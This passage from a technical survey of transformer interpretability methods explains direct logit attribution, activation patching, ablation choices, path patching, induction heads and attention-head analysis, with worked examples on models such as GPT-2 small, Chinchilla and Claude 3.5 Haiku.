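where $a$ is a head's output, here a column vector, and $R(a)$ stands for all later computation. Attribution measures only the first term, the direct effect. A head that acts only at the second "John" gets no credit at all, because the sum includes only outputs at the last position. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) likewise warns that later normalisation and nonlinear computation can make a head's contribution differ from the effect of intervening on it.

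Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, point out that this limitation makes attribution least informative in early layers. Their method propagates the answer's unembedding vector backwards through linear approximations of the later layers, so a component's score also includes its effects through other components. On the Mary and John task in Llama-3.1 8B, the scores for all 1,024 heads correlated at 0.80 with the effects of patching them. The method still misses heads that help the answer by lowering the logits of competing answers, because it tracks only the answer's logit.

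A large contribution can also be misleading when later components cancel it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model. The output of head 0.2 stays in the residual stream until layer 2, where six of the eight heads together write about 91% of its negative. When the researchers stopped those heads from reading it, 91% of the output was still there after the layer's attention heads had run, compared with 12% normally. Attribution nevertheless lists head 0.2 and the heads that erase it as separate contributions of opposite sign. Across ordinary text the two had a correlation of −0.70. (A negative contribution need not be erasure, as heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small show.)

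Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts on which the attribution is plainly wrong. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the attribution suggests that head 0.2 raises the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". But the head's contribution stayed the same when they fed activations from unrelated text into it, so it cannot depend on the prompt. The contributions of four other heads, also large, changed a great deal under the same test. The researchers recommend averaging over prompts with different answers, which cancels a constant bias towards one token, and checking the result with activation patching.

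Oskin compared direct contributions with causal effects on a larger scale. The main model has the architecture of GPT-2 small, and its components are single neurons and single channels of attention heads (each head has 64), 46,080 in total. For 115 predictions that the model made with a probability of at least 30%, Oskin ranked the components by their contribution to the predicted token's logit and counted how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. The count depends heavily on what one takes as the total:

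| Total | Components needed for 90% |
|---|---|
| Sum of all contributions, with their signs | 53 |
| Sum of the positive contributions | 11,974 |
| Sum of the absolute values | 23,971 |

The original GPT-2 small shows the same gap, with 81 components by the signed sum and 21,390 by absolute values. Counting whole heads instead of channels lowers the earlier count of 53 to 24 and raises attention's share of the contribution from 27% to 45%.

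The count is low partly because the net total is small compared with the positive contributions. In Oskin's model, the negative contributions add up to about 20 times the net total and the positive ones to about 21 times, so the 53 components hold only about 4% of the positive contribution. Oskin argues that most of the rest maintains the residual stream, cancels out, and has little to do with the particular answer. Contributions alone cannot show whether this is right, so Oskin set components to zero at the position of the prediction and ran the rest of the model again. Removing the top 128 changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 at random changed at most 5%.

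Direct contribution thus identifies components that matter but overstates how much they matter. Removing the top 4, 16 or 64 components lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42%, 50% and 47% of their summed contributions, respectively. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, which compute something different once the others are gone. Normalisation can have a similar effect, as it did for head A. For single components, the correlation between contribution and the drop in the logit after removal was 0.60. Removing components that contributed less than 5% of the total lowered the logit by about a third of a logit, while removing those that contributed more than 15% lowered it by over two logits.

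Attribution also favoured late layers in this model. The later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half, but removing its top 16 components changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half. Oskin notes that other models do not always show this bias. High scores in late layers can also reflect real effects. Gema and colleagues suspected that their own scores were biased towards late layers, but when they measured heads by patching in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3 12B, the top ten were again mostly in the upper layers. However, the two rankings shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3 12B.

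The components with the largest direct contributions usually can't produce the answer by themselves. Oskin searched for small sets of components that could still produce the predicted token when every other component at that position was set to zero. The typical set had eight components, but the eight with the largest direct contributions produced the token for only 7% of predictions. Many of them depend on inputs from earlier components, and the search succeeded by adding those components back.

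## Testing components by changing their activations

Researchers change a component's output, run the rest of the model, and see how the answer changes, which includes the indirect effects that direct logit attribution misses. This is called activation patching when the new output comes from a run on another prompt.

### The procedure

Suppose we test head 9.6 on the Mary and John task with a counterfactual prompt that swaps the two names: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to".

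1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and save the outputs again.
3. Run it on the counterfactual prompt once more, but replace the output of head 9.6 with the one from step 1. The model computes everything after that from the altered residual stream.

Zhang and Nanda normalise the resulting change. If $LD$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in all three runs, then

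$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}} .$$

An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the counterfactual and −1.5 after the patch, the effect is 1.5/6 = 0.25. Effects can also fall outside this range. Head 11.10 lowers the logit of the right name, so restoring it has a negative effect. Averaging the logit differences over all prompts before dividing is safer, because the ratio for a single prompt becomes huge when its clean and counterfactual runs give nearly the same logit difference.

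Researchers repeat step 3 for every component they want to test. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with a coarser target, the whole residual stream at one layer and position. With the counterfactual prompt that differs from the clean one only at the tenth token, restoring the vector at that position before layer 0 must give an effect of 1. Restoring the vector at the final position after layer 11 must also give 1, since the answer depends on nothing else. The information moves in the layers where the effect fades at the tenth token and appears at the final one.

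Some studies patch several neighbouring layers at once, which can exaggerate how concentrated a computation is. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects from restoring the same layers one at a time. They suggest patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

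In many newer models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so patching these would affect every head in the group. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by patching each head's output separately, just before the output matrix $W_O$. The paper also uses two controls that would be useful in most patching experiments. One takes the activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, so any recovery must come from information that does not depend on the specific tokens. The other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit.

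### What to put in place of the activation

Instead of a value from a matched prompt, one can insert zeros, an average, a value with random noise added, or a constant chosen by optimisation. Researchers usually call these replacements ablations. They remove different things, as an invented example shows. A head outputs 11 when the answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John". A later neuron subtracts 10 from what it reads, so its input is always 1 or −1. On a prompt whose answer is "Mary":

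| Replacement for the head's output | Neuron's input | What the replacement removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| Zero | −10 | Everything, including the constant 10 | Nothing |
| Mean over many prompts | 0 | Whatever varies between those prompts | Whatever they share |
| Value from the counterfactual prompt | −1 | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever they share |
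| Original value plus random noise | 1 plus a random number | An amount that depends on the noise level | Possibly some of the signal |
| Optimised constant | Whichever value does least harm | Everything specific to the prompt | Anything constant that helps |

Zero ablation gives the neuron an input of −10, ten times further from zero than any input it normally gets, so we learn little about how the model normally chooses between names. Zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, and Wang and colleagues thought this was likely because later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation also required keeping more components in the extracted model to maintain good performance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models,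 suggests zero ablation only when no matched pair of inputs exists.

A component can also be necessary under one replacement and irrelevant under another. Miller and colleagues give an example from a tiny transformer built from a known program, which outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". The connection from the input to the transformer's attention head carries only position information, which the program uses. This information is the same in every prompt, so swapping in a value from another prompt changes nothing and the connection appears irrelevant. Replacing the value with zero removes the information and breaks the model. Both results are correct, so the choice of replacement depends on the question being studied. For the Mary and John task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for finding the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for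 finding the one that determines which name.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can hurt the model. It can delete information about the prompt, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. The counterfactual value of −1 in the table does both, because it removes the evidence for "Mary" and adds evidence for "John". To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant

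$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_a(x), M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart they are. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, replacing the median component's activation with this constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18% as much as using a value from a random prompt, and 33% as much as using the mean. None of these replacements contains information about the original prompt, so they all delete the same information. Li and Janson therefore attribute the extra damage to spoofing. If they are right, spoofing causes most of the damage that zero ablation measures on this task.

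Counterfactual values may be better than optimised constants for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues compared circuits found with different replacements. They measured how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. For the same task and model, the distance was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimised constants. The comparison is biased towards counterfactual values because the researchers also used them to score the circuits. But counterfactual values isolate the difference between the two prompts, which is usually what a circuit should explain.

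Researchers have mostly stopped using noise. In the best-known version of the method, they add noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, then restore components one at a time in the damaged run. Zhang and Nanda found that the three heads that copy the right name to the final position gave it an average attention weight of 0.58 on clean prompts. Swapping in the other name preserved this pattern, with the roles of the two names reversed. Under noise, the weights were 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other, so the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Restoring the earlier heads that steer this attention recovered the whole effect after a name swap (1.04 on the normalised scale), but only 0.49 after noise.

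Copying in values from real prompts can also create a state the model never normally reaches, because a component may produce each value on some prompt but never produce them in that combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a disc. If a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both normal. Copying the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from the origin. Such a state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway the model never normally uses, especially if the output matches the researcher's prediction. Grant and colleagues found activations outside the normal range with all three intervention methods they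 tested, though they stress that this alone does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

### Damaging the clean run or restoring the counterfactual one

The procedure above restores a clean activation in the counterfactual run. The reverse procedure puts a counterfactual activation into the clean run. Researchers call the first direction "denoising" and the second "noising", even when no noise is involved. For noising, the numerator of the effect becomes $LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}}$, so an effect of 1 means a complete loss of the clean behaviour.

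Damaging tests whether the model needs a component, and restoring tests whether the component is enough to bring the behaviour back. The two can give opposite answers. Suppose a model's output depends on two inputs, $a$ and $b$, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the counterfactual. Changing only $a$ gives:

| Output | Clean run | Counterfactual run | Clean run with $a$ damaged | Counterfactual run with $a$ restored |
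|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a, b)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 (no effect) | 1 (full recovery) |
| $\min(a, b)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 (full loss) | 0 (no effect) |
| $(a + b)/2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 (half lost) | 0.5 (half recovered) |

The same holds for $b$. If we only damage components one at a time, we miss both inputs to the maximum, even though damaging them together would destroy the output. Restoring components one at a time misses both inputs to the minimum. Damaging and restoring agree when contributions simply add up.

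Both patterns occur in real models. Two heads behave roughly like a maximum when they do the same job, or when the later one takes over if the earlier one fails. They behave more like a minimum when one can only work with the other's output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most programs that search for circuits only damage the clean run, so they tend to miss alternative routes to the answer. The paper proposes searching by both damaging and restoring, then comparing the results. Edges found only by damaging belong to a minimum, edges found only by restoring belong to a maximum, and edges found by both make additive contributions. In the paper's experiments, the maximum pattern typically linked backup routes for the same function, while the minimum pattern often joined routes with different functions that the model needs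 together. The cutoffs must be equally strict for both searches, or some additive edges end up in the wrong group.

Restoring a late component also restores the results of everything it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that continues "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the counterfactual prompt is two random words, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", because the neuron computed that output with both words present. Restoring only the head's output does not bring it back, because "Peace" is still missing. Damaging the head, the neuron or either word embedding breaks the completion. Restoring therefore finds a set of components that all the relevant information passes through, and this set can be much smaller than the circuit.

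Damaging activations usually produces many effects, and restoring them only a few. For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompt pairs that differ in one narrow respect, because damaging then picks out fewer components and it is easier to find any by restoring.

### Direct and indirect effects

Patching a component's output changes what every later component reads, so it measures a total effect. To find out how that effect reaches the answer, one has to patch a connection instead. For example, an invented model has two layers with one component each:

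$$y = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big), \qquad f_0(x) = 2x, \qquad f_1(u) = u^2 .$$

On the clean input $x = 1$, the output is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. On the counterfactual input $x = 0$, it is 0. We can now replace the output of $f_0$, which is 2, with its counterfactual value of 0 in three ways:

| Where the replacement applies | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 10 (total effect) |
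| Only in the final sum | 1 + 0 + 9 = 10 | 2 (direct effect) |
| Only in the input to $f_1$ | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 8 (indirect effect) |

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes the same distinction as intervening on a node or on one of its edges. In a transformer, the direct effect on the logits is easy to measure. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does so by running the model on the counterfactual prompt and, just before the final normalisation, subtracting the component's output and adding its clean one. No later component sees the change. With the normalisation scale held fixed at $\sigma$, and $d$ again the unembedding difference between the two names, this changes the logit difference by

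$$\frac{\left(o_{\text{clean}} - o_{\text{counterfactual}}\right) \cdot d}{\sigma} .$$

Apart from the scale, this is the component's direct logit attribution on the clean prompt minus its attribution on the counterfactual prompt, so a constant bias towards one name cancels out.

The same paper calculates the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total. That works in the example above, where 10 − 2 = 8, but it can fail when the routes interact. Suppose the output is $\max(a, c)$ and $c$ is a copy of $a$. Damaging $a$ everywhere lowers the output from 1 to 0. Damaging only the direct route or only the route through $c$ changes nothing, because the other route still supplies a 1. Subtraction gives an indirect effect of 1 − 0 = 1, although damaging only the indirect route has no effect.

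The same replacement works on the edge between any sender $s$ and any receiver. The receiver's input is a sum, so one exchanges a single term:

$$x_{\text{in}} \;\rightarrow\; x_{\text{in}} - o_s^{\text{clean}} + o_s^{\text{counterfactual}} .$$

All other components read the original $x_{\text{in}}$. If the receiver is an attention head, one can use the altered sum to compute only its query, only its keys or only its values. Altering the query or keys tests whether the sender affects where the head attends, while altering the values tests whether the sender affects what information the head moves.

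Patching edges can distinguish structures that look identical when one patches whole components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two such structures. In one, head A affects the answer only through head B. In the other, A affects the answer directly, and B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens its effect. Patching A or B changes the answer in both cases, but patching the edge from A to the logits changes it only in the second.

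### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace their circuit for the Mary and John task back from the logits. It measures how one head affects another without the help of any head in between. Suppose the sender is head 8.6, the receiver is the query of head 9.6, and we want to damage the route between them. Wang and colleagues use four runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save all outputs.
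2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and save all outputs.
3. Run it on the clean prompt with head 8.6 set to its counterfactual output and every other head frozen at its clean output. Recompute the MLP layers and the normalisation. Save the query that head 9.6 would now compute.
4. Run it on the clean prompt with nothing frozen, but give head 9.6 the query from step 3. Recompute everything after it, including later heads, and measure the logit difference.

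Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every route through them. Step 4 then lets the changed query affect the answer as it normally would, for instance by changing the inputs to later heads. The drop in logit difference therefore measures the importance of one link, including its downstream effects. Making the final residual stream the receiver measures a head's direct effect on the logits.

The MLP layers are not frozen in step 3, so "direct" here means "not through another head". Part of the effect may still pass through one or more MLP layers. Excluding those routes requires freezing the MLP layers too, as patching a single edge does.

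Token positions help identify which of a head's inputs (query, key or value) matters. A sender at the second "John" can influence head 9.6 at the final "to" through the key or value at "John". It can influence the query only if another head moves its information to "to", because head 9.6 forms the query there.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of complete paths from input to output. They give each path its own copy of the input. The two-layer model from before has four paths:

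$$y = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big) .$$

With all four copies equal to 1, the output is 12 as before. Setting $x_0$, $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone to 0 lowers it by 1, 2, 5 or 8, respectively. These drops add up to 16, more than the whole output, so path effects are not shares of the answer. The sum is too large because $f_1$ squares its input, which makes the two paths through it interact.

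To test a claim that only certain paths matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues feed the counterfactual input to all the others. If $\delta$ is the average change in the result, they report

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\delta(\text{all other paths replaced})}{\delta(\text{all paths replaced})} .$$

The researchers used this method to test an account of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "Nathan" has occurred once, a later token "N" makes "athan" much more likely. On the simplest account, the induction head's query comes from the current "N", its key comes from an earlier head's output at "athan", which encodes the preceding token, and its value comes from "athan". The researchers tested each part of this account on paths through the two induction heads of a two-layer model without MLP layers, using text from outside the model's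 training data. On a scale where 0% means no better than treating the two heads as irrelevant, the account scored 64% for the value, 49% for the query and 53% for the key. It scored 28% when all three were tested together.

Some layer 0 heads attend to their own position and so pass on a transformed copy of the token there, which the account left out. Adding those paths raised the figures to 86% for the value and 73% for the query. With a similar change to the key, the three together reached 49%. The attention patterns had suggested the right general mechanism, but only patching showed how much of the heads' effect it left unexplained.

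### How much computing each method needs

Each patch requires at least one more run of the model, so the cost depends mainly on how many things there are to patch. For one pair of fourteen-token prompts in GPT-2 small, with two runs at the start to save the activations:

| What one patches | Number of patches | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each head and MLP layer, at all positions together | 156 | 158 |
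| Each head and MLP layer, at each position | 2,184 | 2,186 |
| Each earlier head's route to the query of head 9.6 (path patching) | 108 | 218 |
| Each edge | 32,491 | 32,493 |
| Each complete path from input to logits | About 95 quadrillion | Out of reach |

Path patching takes two further runs per route because the receiver's new input depends on the recomputed MLP layers. Patching a single edge takes only one, because the new input can be computed from saved outputs. Both counts are per prompt pair, and Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs. Optimised constants take even more compute because each component needs its own gradient descent.

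The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Llama-3.1 8B has about 1.6 million edges, counted the same way as in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues found exact edge patching too slow for their larger models, and they used fewer prompts for it than for other methods even on the small ones. Patching single heads is still feasible in much larger models, and gradients can estimate every head's effect at once. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that such estimates correlated at 0.98 with the exact effects in Llama-3.1 70B.

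Patching only whole components takes less compute, but it can hide which connections matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits by keeping either only the edges a search had selected or every outgoing edge of the components involved. Keeping every outgoing edge raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. To show that one component acts through another, a researcher therefore has to patch the connection between them.

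## Working out what an attention head does

Patching can show that a head matters without showing what it does. To find out, researchers usually look first at where the head attends and then at what it writes. Next they trace which earlier outputs shape its queries, keys and values. They then write a short description of the head, such as "copies the token that followed the current token last time it appeared", which they should test on text they did not use to develop it.

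Attention weights can mislead when read on their own. Because they sum to one, a head must put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. Many heads then attend to the first token, whose value vector is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector, $A_{ij}\lVert x_j W_V \rVert$, to measure the size of the vector that comes from each position. A weight of 0.9 on a first token with a value vector of length 0.1 gives 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a name with a value vector of length 5 gives 0.5.

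One can see what a head writes by multiplying its output by the unembedding, as in direct logit attribution, or by working from the weights alone. If $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, the row for "Mary" in $W_E W_{OV} W_U$ lists how much full attention to "Mary" would change the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. It also leaves out what earlier layers add at "Mary", so it describes heads in later layers less well.

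### How one head feeds another

An earlier head can influence a later one through the later head's query, keys or values. Suppose head 1 reads a vector $y$ at some position and writes $y W_{OV}^1$ at another. Head 2, in a later layer, reads that output in one of these ways:

| Input of head 2 | Term it adds | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Query | $y W_{OV}^1 W_{QK}^2\, x_j^{\top}$ in the attention score | Where this position attends |
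| Key | $x_i W_{QK}^2 \left(y W_{OV}^1\right)^{\top}$ in the attention score | Which later positions attend to this one |
| Value | $y W_{OV}^1 W_{OV}^2$ in the output | What head 2 moves from this position |

Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. In V-composition, the two heads act like a single head with attention pattern $A^2 A^1$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^1 W_{OV}^2$. For example, two heads that each attend one token back can together move information two tokens. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a single head this way because they change the attention pattern.

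The weights also give a rough measure of how strongly two heads are linked. For value composition it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^1 W_{OV}^2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^1 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^2 \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Elhage and colleagues subtract the value that random matrices of the same shape would give. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, they found mainly key composition, which led them to induction heads. (A software bug put an error in their published diagram of these scores, which they later corrected.) A high score means that head 2 can read what head 1 writes. Whether it does so on a given prompt is a question for path patching.

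### Induction heads

In the "Nathan" example, induction heads continued a repeated sequence with the help of an earlier head. The general rule is that after A B ... A, an induction head raises the logit of B. For "Aunt Sally ... Aunt", the steps are:

1. At "Sally", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes a copy of "Aunt" into the residual stream. The vector there now encodes both "Sally" and the token before it.
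2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query encodes "Aunt". Its key at "Sally" also encodes "Aunt", because it includes the previous-token head's output. The two match, so the pair gets a high attention score.
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "Sally" to the second "Aunt", where it raises the logit of "Sally".

The two heads are linked by key composition. If $a$ is the vector for "Aunt", the term that matters in the score is

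$$a\, W_{QK}^{\mathrm{ind}} \left(W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\right)^{\top} a^{\top} .$$

For the rule to work with any repeated token, the combined matrix in the middle must give high scores to pairs of identical tokens and low scores to other pairs. If the matching position scores 8 and 49 other positions score 0, the softmax puts $e^8/(e^8+49)$, or 98%, of the attention on the match.

An induction head depends on another head's output, and a head can affect only heads in later layers. This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. The induction head's attention pattern alone would show the second "Aunt" attending to "Sally", but not that it does so because of what another head wrote at "Sally".

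Tracing this mechanism through the weights is much harder in large models with MLP layers, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The tokens are random so that ordinary word statistics can't help predict them. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the logits of the tokens it attends to (copying).

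The prefix-matching score is the attention weight on those tokens, averaged over positions $i$ in the repeated part:

$$\text{prefix matching} = \operatorname{mean}_i \sum_{j \le i,\; t_{j-1} = t_i} A_{ij} ,$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$. An ideal induction head scores 1. For *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), the researchers repeated 50 random tokens four times and averaged over five such sequences. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30 heads, scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. The test also works outside text. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that reads both text and speech tokens, and reports a similar distribution of prefix-matching heads for random text, random speech and a mixture.

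To measure copying, Olsson and colleagues multiply what a head moves from each position by the unembedding and check the logit of the token at that position, relative to the average logit. Another measure uses only the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W_E W_{OV} W_U$:

$$\text{copying} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|} .$$

A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses this score, which is 1 for an ideal head. But Elhage and colleagues warn that it only measures copying on average. With a vocabulary of two tokens, for instance, the matrix

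$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2 and so a perfect score, yet the second token lowers its own logit by 1. Copying is also too common to identify induction heads by itself. In one of their one-layer models, which can't have induction heads at all, 10 of the 12 heads copied.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads also complete looser patterns, where the earlier text only resembles the current text. They also proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, by which they meant that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than early ones. Experiments that removed induction heads supported this in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Later work on larger models counts against a broad version of the claim. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that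 removing induction heads from Pythia 6.9B hurt its accuracy at learning tasks from a few examples hardly more than removing random heads did. Removing "function vector" heads, which carry a representation of the task, hurt it far more. Olsson and colleagues used a different measure from accuracy on such tasks, so both findings could hold. One of the function-vector heads also behaved like an induction head earlier in training.

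### Heads that pick the right letter

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) was an early test of whether circuit analysis is possible in a large model. The paper studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads, answered exam questions with options A to D. Direct attribution identified 32 heads and 13 MLP layers that together made up 80% of the positive contributions to the right letter. Patching all 45 at once recovered most of the model's performance.

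They then grouped the heads by value-weighted attention. Some heads attended mostly to one fixed letter, and others about equally to all four. Another group, the "correct letter" heads, attended from the last position to the letter of the right answer and copied it to the output.

The heads attend to the letter of the right answer, although the researchers had thought they might attend to the answer's text and retrieve the letter from there. Each letter comes before its answer, so causal attention prevents the vector at "B" from containing anything about answer B. The heads' queries must therefore mainly determine which letter they attend to. Path patching traced those queries to a few earlier heads, above all 24.18, which attends from the last position to the end of the right answer's text. Head 24.18 contributes little to the logits directly but has a large total effect because its output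 feeds into the later heads' queries (query composition). The letter information that the later heads copy comes mostly from MLP layers, which strengthen each letter's identity at its own position.

The next step was to find out what the queries and keys encode. The researchers split each into its average and a part that varies with the prompt, $q = \bar q + \delta_q$ and $k = \bar k + \delta_k$, so that

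$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \delta_q \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \delta_k + \delta_q \cdot \delta_k .$$

Only the last term carried much information about the right letter. Restricting the queries and keys to just three of the head's 128 dimensions caused no loss of performance. In those dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D lie near the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the corner for the right letter.

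This could mean that the heads use a signal for "Nth label in the list". If so, the same three dimensions should work with other labels and layouts, so the researchers changed the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random letters such as O, E, B, P | The three dimensions recovered a third to a half of the loss |
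| Numbers 1 to 4 | Chinchilla did poorly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The signal survived patching between prompts of different lengths, so token position could not explain it. "Nth label" was only partly right, because some of the signal was specific to A, B, C and D. The researchers described the head's operation in a few lines of pseudocode, in which the head compares the correct item's number with each label's number and raises the logit of the best match. They doubted that the pseudocode would predict the head's behaviour on a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

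### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Guessing the meaning of three dimensions and then varying the prompts is slow. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from learned features, which are directions in the residual stream that are active on few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning. If $f_a(i)$ is the activation of feature $a$ at position $i$ and $v_a$ is its direction, then

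$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, v_a + e_i ,$$

where $e_i$ is whatever the features leave out, including a constant. Attention scores multiply a query-side vector by a key-side vector, so they split into pairs:

$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; v_a W_{QK}\, v_b^{\top} + \text{terms with } e_i \text{ or } e_j .$$

Take a prompt in which "Aunt Mary Sue" occurs once and the text later reaches "Aunt Mary". Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate matches between the second "Mary" and "Sue". With invented numbers, they look like this:

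| Query feature | Key feature: token after "Mary" | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.1 | 3.0 |

The score is 7.3, the sum of the four entries, and nearly all of it comes from the diagonal. One match is ordinary induction, and the other is based on meaning.

In the simpler prompt with "Aunt Sally", the researchers tested the second kind of match by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally". The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts. They had to change 3–10% of all heads to get this result, perhaps because later heads compensate when others stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

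The method indicates that heads with the same role in answering multiple-choice questions work differently in Haiku and Chinchilla. When asked what year World War II ended, Haiku chose "(B) 1945". The important heads matched a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question with a "correct answer" feature at the tokens of the answer. Lowering that feature at option B and raising it at A or C changed the model's choice. In Haiku, the information about which answer was right was already in the keys, while in Chinchilla it arrived through the query. Even the average query in Haiku favoured positions marked as correct, an effect that tests on Chinchilla did not find.

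Examining feature pairs also revealed heads that nobody had predicted. When Haiku judges whether a banana is a given colour, one set of heads attends from "yellow" to "banana" because the two match, and another set attends from "red" to "banana" because they do not. Haiku does not seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

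The method explains attention scores but not the weights that the softmax computes from them. A head may attend to a position mainly because every other position scored lower, and finding that out still takes manual inspection. The method can also miss important inputs that fall into the remainder $e_i$. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how Haiku computes its "correct answer" feature because the inputs from other tokens were in that remainder.

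### Replacing a head with a program

A description in words is hard to check exactly. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python functions that predict a head's attention weights from the text alone. The language model saw samples of the head's attention on simple children's stories, wrote a program and revised it once after seeing where it fitted best and worst. The researchers scored the fit between the real weights $A$ and the predicted weights $\hat A$ as

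$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})} .$$

They then let every head use the best-fitting program from the whole collection, which was usually written for a different head. Average fits for GPT-2 small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 3B were between about 0.6 and 0.8. A simple program can reach such a score. If a head puts 80% of its weight on the first token and 20% on one that matters, a program that always attends to the first token scores 0.8/1.2, or 0.67.

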